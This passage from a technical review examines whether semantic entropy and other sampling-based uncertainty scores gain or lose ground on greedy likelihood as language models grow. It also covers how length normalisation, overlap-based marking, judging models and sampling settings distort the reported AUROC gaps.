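The paper's closest measure to a likelihood score is margin probability, an extra baseline in the appendix. It is the probability of the model's best answer minus that of its second-best answer, both found by beam search. On CoQA, with 13 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of only 0.54. However, margin probability is a poor substitute for greedy likelihood. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.40 give the same margin as 0.12 and 0.02, although the best answer is about four times as likely in the first case. The margin also shrinks when the two best answers are different wordings of the same thing, such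 as "Edison" and "Thomas Edison".

Greedy likelihood might have matched semantic entropy on OPT. On short answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 base model, Aichberger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.824 for greedy likelihood and 0.795 for length-normalised predictive entropy. That difference of 0.029 is slightly larger than semantic entropy's lead of 0.026 over the same entropy measure on OPT. If greedy likelihood had a similar edge on OPT, semantic entropy would have had no lead over it, even at the largest size. The OPT results can't rule this out, but the models and marking rules differ, so the edge may not carry over.

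Farquhar and colleagues report in the blog post about their 2024 paper that bugs in the handling of tokens had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been. They also replaced the 2023 estimator of semantic entropy. Fixing the bugs and changing the estimator would not necessarily remove the trend, but would probably change the size of the lead at each model size.

### Llama 2 and Falcon from 7 to 70 billion parameters

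The 2024 paper covers newer and larger models. Farquhar and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Falcon (7 and 40 billion) and Mistral (7 billion). They took 400 test questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and maths word problems. The models answered in full sentences, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference answer.

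The AUROC of semantic entropy stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across all the families and sizes, without the steady improvement seen in OPT. Semantic entropy beat the baselines at every size, but p(True) seemed to improve as the models grew, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it might become more competitive for very capable models. Since p(True) also needs samples, this would narrow the gap between two sampling-based scores without improving the scores computed from a single pass.

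The remaining baselines were length-normalised predictive entropy and embedding regression, a classifier that predicts from the model's internal state whether its answer is right. Embedding regression doesn't require sampling extra answers, but it must be trained on questions with known answers, and it does not use the probability of the answer. The comparison again omits greedy likelihood. If semantic entropy's performance is roughly flat from 7 to 70 billion parameters, any large change in the sampling advantage would have to come from greedy likelihood. But its range of 0.03 across those sizes is as wide as many of the gaps between the two kinds of score.

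*SELFDOUBT* (2026), a more recent comparison, also cannot show whether the sampling advantage changed with size, because its plot mixes model families and has no likelihood score. It plots AUROC against size for reasoning models, from Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters to GPT OSS with 120 billion. The paper's own score, which compares signs of hedging and verification in the model's written reasoning, rose from 0.775 to 0.841, while semantic entropy changed less steadily.

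### PaLM from 8 to 540 billion parameters

Cole and colleagues compared likelihood with sampling repetition in PaLM base models of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. One of their two question sets contained questions from Google searches that annotators had judged to have a single clear meaning. The other was AmbigQA, which centres on ambiguous questions. For example, the answer to where "the new Fallout game" takes place depends on which game the user means. An answer to an ambiguous question counted as correct if it fitted any of the listed interpretations.

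| Questions | Parameters | Correct answers | Likelihood AUROC | Repetition AUROC | Sampling advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 8 billion | 16.0% | 0.829 | 0.800 | −0.029 |
| Clear | 62 billion | 38.8% | 0.823 | 0.836 | +0.013 |
| Clear | 540 billion | 51.7% | 0.843 | 0.830 | −0.013 |
| Ambiguous | 8 billion | 14.8% | 0.699 | 0.814 | +0.115 |
| Ambiguous | 62 billion | 34.6% | 0.690 | 0.805 | +0.115 |
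| Ambiguous | 540 billion | 44.8% | 0.731 | 0.821 | +0.090 |

On clear questions, the sampling advantage rose and then fell. On ambiguous ones, it stayed the same and then fell by 0.025 between 62 and 540 billion parameters, because likelihood improved more than repetition. This drop is the only part of the table that fits the hypothesis well, and most of the advantage remained after it.

The likelihood results also fit poorly with the hypothesis's assumption that a small model's probabilities are noisy. The smallest PaLM model answered only 16 per cent of the clear questions correctly, but its likelihood scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as the largest model's did.

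Cole and colleagues tried a second sampling-based score, sampling diversity, which treats the model as more confident when its ten samples contain fewer distinct answers. Its advantage over likelihood showed no steady trend with model size either. From the smallest model to the largest, the advantage was −0.016, +0.003 and −0.029 on clear questions, and +0.048, +0.067 and +0.036 on ambiguous ones.

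In their abstract, Cole and colleagues call repetition the most reliable approach across model scales. By AUROC, repetition did best on ambiguous questions at every size, but likelihood did better on clear questions at two of the three sizes. In the body of the paper, they say more cautiously that both methods work relatively well on clear questions and that the ranking depends on the metric.

Another of their metrics is the share of questions that a system can answer while staying at least 80 per cent accurate, starting with those that have the highest confidence scores. On clear questions, repetition raised this share from 18.8 to 24.5 per cent for the middle model, but only from 44.2 to 45.4 per cent for the largest. On ambiguous questions, it made no difference for the middle model (3.4 per cent with either score) and raised the share from 17.4 to 26.2 per cent for the largest. For the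 smallest model, the share was below 1 per cent with either score on both sets. A large advantage in AUROC is of little use when a model gets so few answers right, so sampling had a practical benefit on ambiguous questions only at the largest size.

On clear questions, the calibration error of likelihood rose from 0.038 in the smallest model to 0.141 in the largest, while that of repetition fell from 0.162 to 0.103. Repetition was therefore worse calibrated than likelihood in the smallest model but better calibrated in the largest, and the same was true on ambiguous questions. However, rescaling the likelihoods could reduce their calibration error without changing their AUROC. A small model that is usually wrong and gives most of its answers low probabilities will also look well calibrated, even if those probabilities are poor at separating right answers from wrong ones.

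The paper gives no standard errors for these AUROCs. By a common approximation, an AUROC of 0.83 has a standard error of about 0.013 if the model answers half of 1,000 questions correctly, and about 0.02 if it answers only 16 per cent correctly. With standard errors of that size, the differences on clear questions could easily be noise, but those on ambiguous questions are too large to be.

### Did ambiguity or length cause the large gap?

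The large advantage on ambiguous questions may come mostly from the prompt rather than from the ambiguity. The prompt for those questions contained worked examples in which the model first wrote an interpretation of the question before answering it. Cole and colleagues warn in a footnote that these interpretations sometimes made the output longer, which confounds the use of likelihood. An unusual phrasing of the interpretation can lower the likelihood even if the model assigns the answer itself a high probability. Repetition avoids this problem because it compares only the final answers.

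Another of their experiments shows how large such an effect can be. They asked the largest PaLM model the same clear questions with prompts that called for both a long and a short answer. Some prompts put the long answer first, and others the short one.

| Prompt format, clear questions, 540 billion parameters | Likelihood AUROC | Repetition AUROC | Sampling advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer only | 0.843 | 0.830 | −0.013 |
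| Short answer, then long answer | 0.835 | 0.832 | −0.003 |
| Long answer, then short answer | 0.656 | 0.848 | +0.192 |
| Long answer, then short answer (hand-written examples) | 0.756 | 0.838 | +0.082 |

When the model wrote a long answer before the short one, sampling gained an advantage of 0.192 on questions where it previously had none. This was larger than any of the advantages on ambiguous questions. Part of it may be an artefact, because the model sometimes ran out of space before it reached the short answer, and accuracy fell from 51.7 to 42.5 per cent. With hand-written examples, accuracy was 50.5 per cent, close to the original, and the advantage was still 0.082. Extra text before the answer can therefore produce much of the gap on its own, as expected if variation in wording outweighs the part of the likelihood that reflects meaning.

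Models of all three sizes wrote interpretations, so this problem doesn't by itself explain any change with size. But it does mean the advantage of about 0.1 on ambiguous questions may not apply to a system that gives only an answer.

### Llama-3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters

Aichberger and colleagues ran the most direct test, because they compared greedy likelihood with semantic entropy itself. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1 at two sizes on TriviaQA (more than 3,000 questions), NQ-Open (more than 3,600 questions from Google searches) and SVAMP (more than 300 elementary maths word problems). Each model answered every question once in a short phrase and once in a full sentence.

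They marked the short answers in two ways, by word overlap with the reference answer (with a threshold of 0.5) and by Llama-3.1 70B's judgement. For full sentences they used only the model's judgement, because even a correct sentence overlaps too little with a short reference answer.

For each combination, they computed greedy likelihood and five scores based on ten samples: predictive entropy and semantic entropy, each with and without length normalisation, and discrete semantic entropy. The next table shows the AUROC of the best of these five minus that of greedy likelihood, averaged over the three datasets.

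| Model | Short answers, marked by word overlap | Short answers, marked by a model | Full sentences, marked by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 8 billion | −0.020 | −0.007 | −0.049 |
| Base, 70 billion | −0.017 | −0.001 | −0.078 |
| Tuned, 8 billion | −0.024 | −0.013 | −0.006 |
| Tuned, 70 billion | +0.007 | +0.010 | +0.038 |

Greedy likelihood beat all five sampling-based scores in every comparison at 8 billion parameters, so sampling had no advantage that could shrink as the models grew. Greedy likelihood still led in the base models at 70 billion parameters, and its lead grew for full sentences, but it lost its lead in the tuned models as size increased.

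Aichberger and colleagues emphasise that greedy likelihood came first in 13 of their 18 comparisons, which also include a 7-billion-parameter model from another family. Three of the five exceptions are the comparisons for the largest tuned model, which has 70 billion parameters. The overall count does not show that greedy likelihood did worst, relative to sampling, on this model.

### Which score changed?

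The separate AUROCs show that the gap between the two scores changed in the tuned models mostly because greedy likelihood got worse.

| Model and answers | Greedy likelihood, 8 → 70 billion | Best sampling-based score, 8 → 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base, short, word overlap | 0.824 → 0.820 | 0.804 → 0.803 |
| Base, short, marked by a model | 0.726 → 0.723 | 0.719 → 0.722 |
| Base, full sentences | 0.649 → 0.649 | 0.600 → 0.571 |
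| Tuned, short, word overlap | 0.838 → 0.792 | 0.814 → 0.799 |
| Tuned, short, marked by a model | 0.722 → 0.699 | 0.709 → 0.709 |
| Tuned, full sentences | 0.615 → 0.562 | 0.609 → 0.600 |

Greedy likelihood did not improve with size in any row. This undercuts the mechanism behind the hypothesis.

AUROC is calculated from each model's own right and wrong answers, so a lower value for a larger model doesn't necessarily mean that the model has less information about its errors. A larger model gets many of the easier questions right, and its remaining errors may be harder to detect. However, the sampling-based scores were tested on the same errors, and in the tuned models their AUROC fell much less. The probability of the single greedy answer became less informative, but the averages alone don't show why.

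The full-sentence results for base models also go against the argument that longer, more varied phrasing makes sampling's advantage grow. Greedy likelihood stayed at 0.649 while the best sampling-based score fell.

### Does picking the best of five scores matter?

Comparing greedy likelihood with the best of five sampling-based scores favours sampling, because the best of several noisy results tends to owe something to chance. If all five scores were equally good and their AUROCs had independent errors with a standard error of 0.012, the highest would exceed the true value by about 0.014 on average. But the five scores share the same samples, so their errors are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, the excess would be about 0.006. That is close to the advantages of 0.007 and 0.010 for short answers from the large tuned model, but far below the 0.038 for full sentences.

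Aichberger and colleagues also gave sampling some help by using separate questions to choose the best of three temperatures for each dataset, a setting that greedy likelihood doesn't have.

The best score also varies between models, so the best-of-five gap can change because a different score is best. To avoid this, the table uses the same version of semantic entropy at both sizes and shows its AUROC minus that of greedy likelihood.

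| Model and answers, 8 → 70 billion | Semantic entropy | Length-normalised semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, short, word overlap | −0.049 → −0.027 | −0.031 → −0.017 | −0.020 → −0.029 |
| Base, short, marked by a model | −0.036 → −0.005 | −0.020 → −0.001 | −0.007 → −0.008 |
| Base, full sentences | −0.104 → −0.091 | −0.096 → −0.080 | −0.049 → −0.078 |
| Tuned, short, word overlap | −0.033 → −0.002 | −0.024 → +0.007 | −0.032 → −0.009 |
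| Tuned, short, marked by a model | −0.018 → +0.004 | −0.013 → +0.010 | −0.028 → 0.000 |
| Tuned, full sentences | −0.016 → +0.006 | −0.014 → +0.033 | −0.006 → +0.038 |

In the tuned models, all three versions improved relative to greedy likelihood as model size increased. In the base models, the two versions that use token probabilities also improved relative to it, but discrete semantic entropy, which was already behind at 8 billion parameters, fell further behind. This is the only result in the direction that the hypothesis predicts.

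In the Llama-3.1 base models, semantic entropy improved relative to predictive entropy as size increased, as it did in OPT. The difference (semantic minus predictive entropy, neither length-normalised) rose from −0.001 to +0.018 for short answers marked by word overlap, and from −0.017 to +0.006 for full sentences. Semantic entropy still trailed greedy likelihood at both sizes. The trend that Kuhn and colleagues found in OPT may therefore well be real without implying that sampling beats a single pass.

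### How certain are the differences?

The standard errors in the Llama-3.1 results are mostly between 0.01 and 0.02, about as large as many of the gaps. McCabe and colleagues suggest a useful way to compare such results. They treat each AUROC as an uncertain estimate, draw random values for two competing scores from their uncertainty distributions, and count how often each score has the higher value.

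If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, a formula gives the same result without simulation. For an observed sampling advantage $\Delta$ and standard errors $s_1$ and $s_2$, the probability that the sampling-based score wins is

$$P(\text{sampling wins}) = \Phi\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For full sentences from the large tuned model, $\Delta$ is 0.038 and both standard errors are 0.014, which gives 97 per cent. For the small tuned model, the figure is 36 per cent. For short answers marked by word overlap, it rises from less than 1 per cent to 69 per cent, and for those marked by a model, from 26 to 62 per cent.

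Greedy likelihood's lead in the small tuned model is well established only for short answers graded by word overlap. In the large tuned model, sampling leads, but this is well established only for full-sentence answers. For the Llama-3.1 models, Aichberger and colleagues found that greedy likelihood's lead over the best sampling-based score was statistically significant in three of six comparisons at 8 billion parameters and in one of six at 70 billion.

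The change in the advantage between the two model sizes is less certain than the advantage at either size, because it combines the errors of four AUROCs. For short answers from the tuned models, graded by word overlap, the advantage rose by 0.031, with a standard error of 0.017 if the four errors are independent. For full sentences, it rose by 0.044, with a standard error of 0.026. Both increases are smaller than two standard errors.

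That calculation probably overstates the standard errors. Both scores rate the same answers, so an unusual set of questions will tend to raise or lower both AUROCs together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.7, the standard errors of the two changes would fall to about 0.010 and 0.014, and both changes would exceed three standard errors. For short answers marked by a model, the rise of 0.023 would still be about one standard error. Settling this would take a paired analysis, which resamples the questions and recomputes both AUROCs each time.

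### A small maths dataset drives much of the shift

Farquhar and colleagues left out standard errors for their averages, arguing that consistent rankings across datasets are more informative. By this criterion, the direction of the shift in the tuned Llama-3.1 models looks fairly reliable, but its size varies across datasets. The table shows the best sampling-based score minus greedy likelihood for each dataset.

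| Tuned models, 8 → 70 billion | Short, word overlap | Short, marked by a model | Full sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.009 → +0.004 | −0.006 → −0.016 | +0.008 → +0.028 |
| NQ-Open | −0.018 → +0.005 | +0.003 → +0.021 | +0.016 → +0.029 |
| SVAMP | −0.017 → about +0.01 | −0.017 → +0.049 | −0.031 → +0.066 |

The advantage rose in eight of the nine cases. In the same comparison for the base models, it rose in five cases and fell in four, which is about what chance would produce.

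SVAMP had the largest rises. It has less than a tenth as many questions as either of the other datasets but counts equally in the average. It accounts for nearly all of the average rise for short answers marked by a model and about three quarters of the rise for full sentences. Without it, the average rises would be about 0.018, 0.004 and 0.017 for the three columns.

SVAMP is also the noisiest of the three. If a model solves 90 per cent of 300 problems, only 30 wrong answers remain, and an AUROC of 0.6 would have a standard error of about 0.05. The rise of 0.097 for full sentences on SVAMP is therefore much weaker evidence than its size suggests. It is also debatable whether elementary maths should count for a third of a test that is otherwise about factual recall.

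Aichberger and colleagues also replaced the greedy answer with one found by a beam search of width five. For the tuned models, the advantage of sampling-based uncertainty again rose with model size, from −0.026 to +0.006 for short answers marked by word overlap and from +0.027 to +0.040 for full sentences. This suggests that the shift doesn't depend on greedy decoding, but it isn't an independent confirmation, because the models and questions were the same.

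They also measured accuracy after discarding the fifth of answers with the highest uncertainty. For the large tuned model, the best sampling-based score and greedy likelihood gave accuracies within 0.010 of each other under every marking method, a difference of at most about one correct answer per hundred kept.

### Two sizes don't make a trend

Even a precise measurement of the difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters would not show how the advantage changes between or beyond those sizes. On clear questions, PaLM's sampling advantage rose by 0.042 from 8 to 62 billion parameters, a size increase close to Llama-3.1's, and then fell by 0.026 from 62 to 540 billion. Testing only two of the PaLM models could therefore have suggested that the advantage grows or shrinks with size, depending on which two were tested.

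## How much of the difference comes from the way it is measured?

Many of the AUROC gaps between sampling-based and likelihood scores are only 0.01 or 0.02, and routine choices in setting up a test can change them by more than that. Some of these choices affect large and small models differently, so they can create or hide a trend with model size.

### Dividing likelihood by length

Aichberger and colleagues computed greedy likelihood for their Llama-3.1 models both with and without dividing by the number of tokens. The division lowered the AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.013 on short answers, but by up to 0.120 on full sentences. The last two columns of the table show the AUROC of the best of their five sampling-based scores minus the AUROC of each version of greedy likelihood.

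| Model, full sentences | Greedy likelihood | Length-normalised likelihood | Advantage over greedy likelihood | Advantage over length-normalised likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 8 billion | 0.649 | 0.532 | −0.049 | +0.068 |
| Base, 70 billion | 0.649 | 0.529 | −0.078 | +0.042 |
| Tuned, 8 billion | 0.615 | 0.542 | −0.006 | +0.067 |
| Tuned, 70 billion | 0.562 | 0.539 | +0.038 | +0.061 |

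For the small base model, the best sampling-based score has an AUROC of 0.600, which is between the AUROCs of length-normalised and greedy likelihood. Sampling would appear clearly better at both model sizes if a paper tested only length-normalised likelihood, and worse at both if it tested only greedy likelihood.

The size trend also depends on which likelihood score is used for comparison. In the base models, the advantage over length-normalised likelihood shrinks with size as hypothesised, from 0.068 to 0.042, but only because the best sampling-based score gets worse. The likelihood score doesn't improve. In the tuned models, sampling gains 0.044 on greedy likelihood as size increases and loses 0.006 against the length-normalised version, which is practically no change.

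The tuned models' results may also help explain why greedy likelihood got worse with size. Greedy likelihood is the length-normalised score multiplied by the number of tokens. The length-normalised score stayed at about 0.54, so greedy likelihood got worse mainly because multiplying by length helped less in the larger model. Perhaps the small tuned model writes longer sentences when it is wrong, while the large one writes sentences of similar length whether it is right or wrong. The evidence for this is weak, because 0.54 is so close to chance that the length-normalised score had little room to fall. On short answers, the scores with and without length normalisation fell by similar amounts, so length can't explain much of the decline there.

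Aichberger and colleagues instead argue that normalisation does harm by diluting the few improbable tokens, which carry most of the information about errors. Testing the token count on its own as a score would help separate the two explanations.

Aichberger and colleagues report that several papers use perplexity as their only single-answer baseline. Perplexity ranks answers exactly as length-normalised likelihood does. Length normalisation hurts likelihood scores but tends to help sampling-based ones, so applying it to every score favours sampling. Across all the tests in the same paper, it raised the average AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.690 to 0.703.

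Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, conclude that length normalisation is harmful in almost all of their settings. The paper shares three authors with the one that proposed greedy likelihood, so it isn't independent confirmation. Its question-answering results are also more mixed than this conclusion suggests. Perplexity was among the best three of 14 scores in 12.5 per cent of tests, and greedy likelihood in 37.5 per cent. But the length-normalised version of semantic entropy was among the best three in 56 per cent of tests, and the unnormalised version in 12.5 per cent.

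### Marking by word overlap

A common measure of word overlap is the F1 score, which combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference (precision) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer (recall). If the reference is "Paris" and a model answers "Paris is France's capital", precision is 1/4 and recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times 1}{\frac{1}{4} + 1} = 0.4$$

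With the usual threshold of 0.5, this correct answer is marked wrong because it is too long. Greedy likelihood has a similar bias against long answers, so both the marking rule and the score penalize this answer for its length, and the AUROC calculation counts their agreement as a success for the score.

Santilli and colleagues show mathematically and experimentally that any bias shared by the score and the marking rule shifts the AUROC in a consistent direction. Adding more questions would reduce random error but not this shift. Length bias is the most severe case they know of, but they suspect that a judging model's bias toward certain vocabulary or styles could have a similar effect on some scores.

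In the Llama-3.1 results for short answers, marking with a judging model instead of word overlap moved the gap in sampling's favour for all four models, as expected if word overlap favours greedy likelihood. The shift was 0.013 for the base model and 0.011 for the tuned model at 8 billion parameters, and 0.016 and 0.003 at 70 billion. These shifts are small and show no clear dependence on model size. However, the prompts asked for short phrases, so answer length could vary little. In a test with free-form answers, if a larger model wrote fuller answers, word overlap would mark more of its correct answers wrong.

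Ielanskyi and colleagues found a cruder problem in two other overlap measures. ROUGE-2 counts matching pairs of words, and BLEU counts matching phrases of up to four words. The standard implementation of ROUGE-2 returns zero if either the answer or the reference has fewer than two words, and that of BLEU returns zero if either has fewer than four. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have only one or two words, so a correct answer of "Paris" scores zero.

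They also measured how much a researcher could improve a method's ranking by choosing a favorable marking rule. For each method, they compared how often it ranked in the top three under an average of several judging models with how often it did under its most favorable rule.

| Score | Among the best three, average of judges | Among the best three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy likelihood | 37.5% | 68.8% |
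| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length-normalised semantic entropy | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| Number of tokens in the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |

The two likelihood scores gain more from a favourable rule than either version of semantic entropy does. Length-normalised semantic entropy ranks in the top three more often than greedy likelihood when the judges are averaged, but the two are about level when each score gets its most favourable rule.

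Token count alone did nearly as well as greedy likelihood, which fits the idea that much of greedy likelihood's success comes from length. Models may well ramble on questions they can't answer, which would make length a real warning sign. But if judges are more likely to mark a correct answer wrong when it is long, the signal is an artefact of the marking. Human marks on a sample of long and short answers could distinguish the two cases.

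### Marking by a judging model

A judging model avoids the crude mistakes of word overlap, but its marks can change with the prompt, the choice of model and even a repeated run. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimated that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC can reach 0.04. Averaging the AUROC over four judges roughly halved this standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further benefit. The difference in AUROC between two uncertainty scores is probably less noisy, because both are evaluated against the same marks.

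Aichberger and colleagues used one judge to compute the AUROCs in the Llama-3.1 experiment, but they also report accuracies from a second judge, labelled "LLM-Instruct". They used greedy likelihood to discard the most uncertain fifth of the large tuned model's full-sentence answers. One judge marked 71.5 per cent of the remaining answers as correct and the other marked 85.1 per cent, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 13.6 per cent of them. For the small tuned model, the figures were 65.2 and 73.4 per cent, so the judges must have disagreed on at least 8.2 per cent.

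The correctness marks are therefore least certain for the model and answer type where sampling had its largest lead. Discrete semantic entropy is still slightly ahead of greedy likelihood there under both judges, by 0.006 and 0.010 in the accuracy of the answers kept, so which method leads does not seem to depend on the judge.

Random marking errors can also create a size trend by themselves. Let $\alpha$ be the share of answers marked wrong that are really right, and $\beta$ the share of answers marked right that are really wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with either uncertainty score, then

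$$\text{measured AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1 - \alpha - \beta)\left(\text{true AUROC} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The sampling advantage is a difference between two AUROCs, so it shrinks by the same factor. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive the version for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both equal the error rate $p$ and the factor is $1 - 2p$. They point out that such noise affects all methods alike in large samples, so it doesn't change their ranking.

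Judge errors don't reduce the measured advantage equally for all models. Suppose a judge mislabels 5 per cent of answers at random. For a model with 50 per cent accuracy, the measured advantage is 0.90 times the true one, so a true advantage of 0.050 is measured as 0.045. For a model with 94 per cent accuracy, so few answers are wrong that 45 per cent of those marked wrong are actually correct. The factor drops to 0.55, and the same advantage is measured as 0.027. If larger models are more accurate, the measured advantage will shrink even when the true one is constant.

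How much this matters depends on the questions. On CoQA, Ielanskyi and colleagues measured accuracies of 54 per cent for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 base model and 73 per cent for the 70-billion one. With the same 5 per cent error rate, an advantage of 0.050 would be measured as 0.045 and 0.043, a negligible distortion. On the answerable questions of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the tuned versions of both models reached 94 per cent. Tests with accuracy that close to the ceiling are poorly suited to detecting a difference between uncertainty scores.

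Tasks with exact marking avoid the problem. Ielanskyi and colleagues used programming problems marked by unit tests, and writing tasks with constraints that a program can check. Greedy likelihood did well on the longer outputs in code generation, and so did EigenScore, a sampling-based score computed from the model's internal representations of its answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues summarise these results across models, so the results don't show whether the gap changes with model size.

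### Semantic entropy on long answers

Semantic entropy has measurement problems of its own, and most of them get worse as answers get longer. Suppose ten sampled sentences all say that a treaty was signed in Vienna, but each adds a different detail about the ceremony. Strict two-way entailment puts them in ten clusters, so discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.30, the same score it would give ten sentences that each named a different city.

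*Beyond Semantic Entropy* (Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) found signs of this even in quite short answers. For Llama-3.1 8B on SQuAD, the rank correlation between average answer length and the number of clusters was 0.83. Once nearly every sample has its own cluster, discrete semantic entropy is almost constant and can't rank the questions. The version that uses token probabilities approaches predictive entropy, because almost no samples are merged.

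Their alternative drops the clusters and measures how similar each answer is to all the others:

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \sum_{j=1}^{n} \exp\left(\frac{f(a_i, a_j)}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the sampled answers, $f$ is a measure of similarity, such as word overlap, and $\tau$ is a scale factor. Ten answers that all name Vienna would be more similar than ten that name different cities, so they would get a lower uncertainty score. The new score had a higher average AUROC than semantic entropy over five question-answering datasets, for both Llama-3.1 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Its lead on SQuAD was largest on questions whose sampled answers formed many clusters. So some of the apparent weakness of sampling comes from how the answers are clustered.

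This would bias a size comparison if larger models wrote longer answers. Nguyen and colleagues report that answers averaged 2.3 words for Llama 2 7B, 4.1 for Llama-3.1 8B and 4.9 for Phi-3-mini, the smallest of the three. Length seems to have depended on the model's generation and training rather than its size, so a study that compares an old small model with a new large one could mistake a change in answer style for an effect of size.

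Semantic entropy can fail altogether when the outputs are paragraphs of reasoning. In *UMAS*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which several copies of a model discuss a question over several rounds. They scored the final output using five samples, on 200 questions from each of five datasets. With Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta with 109 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than chance, while the likelihood of a single output had an average of 0.627.

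When Li and colleagues compared condensed versions of the outputs instead of the full text, semantic entropy's score rose to 0.555, which removed about half of its deficit against likelihood without any change to the model. With GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, the same step raised the score from 0.498 to 0.542, against 0.615 for likelihood. Semantic entropy scored below likelihood in both models, so this failure isn't evidence that sampling stops working at large sizes. Four of the five datasets have multiple-choice or numerical answers, so one could extract the final answer from each sample and compare those directly, without an entailment model.

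### Temperature and the number of samples

Nguyen and colleagues found that their similarity-based score performed worse at sampling temperatures of 0.5 and 2.0 than at values in between. They also found that drawing more than about ten answers helped little at low temperatures.

The effect of a sampling temperature depends on how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. At a temperature of 1, all ten samples agree 90 per cent of the time. At 1.5, the probabilities become about 0.955 and 0.045, and all ten agree 63 per cent of the time. At 0.5, they almost always agree. A model with more concentrated probabilities may therefore need a higher temperature before its samples differ. If larger or tuned models have more concentrated probabilities, a temperature chosen on a small base model will put sampling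 at a disadvantage on them.

Discrete semantic entropy comes out too low when it is computed from few samples. McCabe and colleagues measured this error in five tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with semantic entropy computed from 100 samples and their token probabilities, which they treated as the true value. On average, the discrete score remained somewhat low even with more samples.

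Their correction borrows from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species a survey has missed. If many meanings appear only once in the sample, there are probably others that haven't appeared at all. With $k$ observed clusters, $n$ samples and $f_1$ clusters that contain a single answer, the basic estimate of the total number of meanings is

$$\frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

If ten answers fall into clusters of seven, one, one and one, the estimate is 4 × 10 / 7, or 5.7 meanings instead of the four observed. The formula fails when every answer has its own cluster, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with an estimate based on how strongly the answers entail one another.

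The combined estimate reduced the error in entropy for every model and dataset. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the mean squared error for Llama-3.1 8B fell from 0.68 to 0.45. The corrected entropy also ranked above both discrete and ordinary semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, and the estimated number of meanings did at least as well without any entropy calculation. Studies that use plain discrete semantic entropy therefore understate how well ten samples can detect wrong answers.

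A downward bias matters less for AUROC than these errors suggest. It does harm only when it differs between questions, for example when some have many rare meanings and others have none. McCabe and colleagues also note that clustering mistakes that split equivalent answers can outweigh the bias and make the estimate too high.

It isn't clear whether the bias changes with size. The largest model, Gemma-3 12B, had the smallest error on three of the four datasets. On HotpotQA its mean squared error was 0.09, compared with 0.46 to 0.68 for the other models. But on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, its error of 1.79 was about the same as the others'. Size may not explain the smaller errors, because the five models come from different families and generations, and a confident model has less entropy to underestimate.

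### What a fair comparison across sizes must hold fixed

A fair comparison across model sizes should use models from one family and generation, with the same kind of training, and give them the same questions and prompt. Both scores should be checked against the same judgments of which answers are correct, preferably made by several judges outside the family being tested. It is fairer to choose each model's temperature through the same search, on separate questions, than to use one temperature for all of them. The number of samples and the clustering method should stay constant, and the version of each score should be fixed in advance.

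Answers can differ in length even when the prompt is held fixed. One way to control for this is to calculate the AUROC only from pairs of a right and a wrong answer with the same number of tokens. Greedy likelihood and its length-normalised version rank such pairs identically, and neither can benefit from length. If the sampling advantage still changes with model size on these pairs, answer length isn't the cause.

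Researchers can't hold accuracy fixed on a given set of questions, because larger models usually get more of them right. They can reduce the problem by avoiding datasets where accuracy is near the ceiling and dropping questions on which the judges disagree. They should also report both AUROCs along with the gap, since two useless scores have a gap of zero. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 methods of detecting false answers on 12 open models and found that most established methods performed near chance once flaws in the benchmarks were removed. Before that, a simple comparison of texts, with no access to the model's internals, had been nearly perfect.

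The Llama-3.1 experiment meets most of these conditions. Its main weaknesses are that the judge came from the model family being tested, and that the comparison doesn't separate the effect of answer length from that of token probabilities. Both matter most for full-sentence answers, where tuned models showed the largest apparent growth in the sampling advantage.

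## Do other model families and tasks show the same pattern?

The PaLM and Llama-3.1 experiments give conflicting results on how sampling's advantage changes with model size. Studies from 2025 and 2026 add more model families and some medical questions. Only one, on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reports both sampling-based and likelihood scores for three sizes from the same family, and it shows no overall trend. Most of the others compare models that differ in more than size. In these studies, the choice of questions and the test setup affect sampling's advantage at least as much as model size does.

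### Clinical questions

The closest support for the hypothesis comes from Testoni and Calixto, who found that semantic entropy already worked well on a 3-billion-parameter model. They tested models on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from eleven medical specialties. Each model wrote a free-text answer with the letter of its chosen option in square brackets. They drew ten answers per question and computed the entropy over the chosen options, so they didn't need an entailment model to cluster the answers.

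Greedy likelihood was at a disadvantage in this setup because Testoni and Calixto computed it over the full written answer, including any explanation, while semantic entropy used only the chosen option. The extra text may explain part of greedy likelihood's poor results, as with the interpretations that PaLM wrote before its answers. The probability of the option letter alone would have been a fairer comparison.

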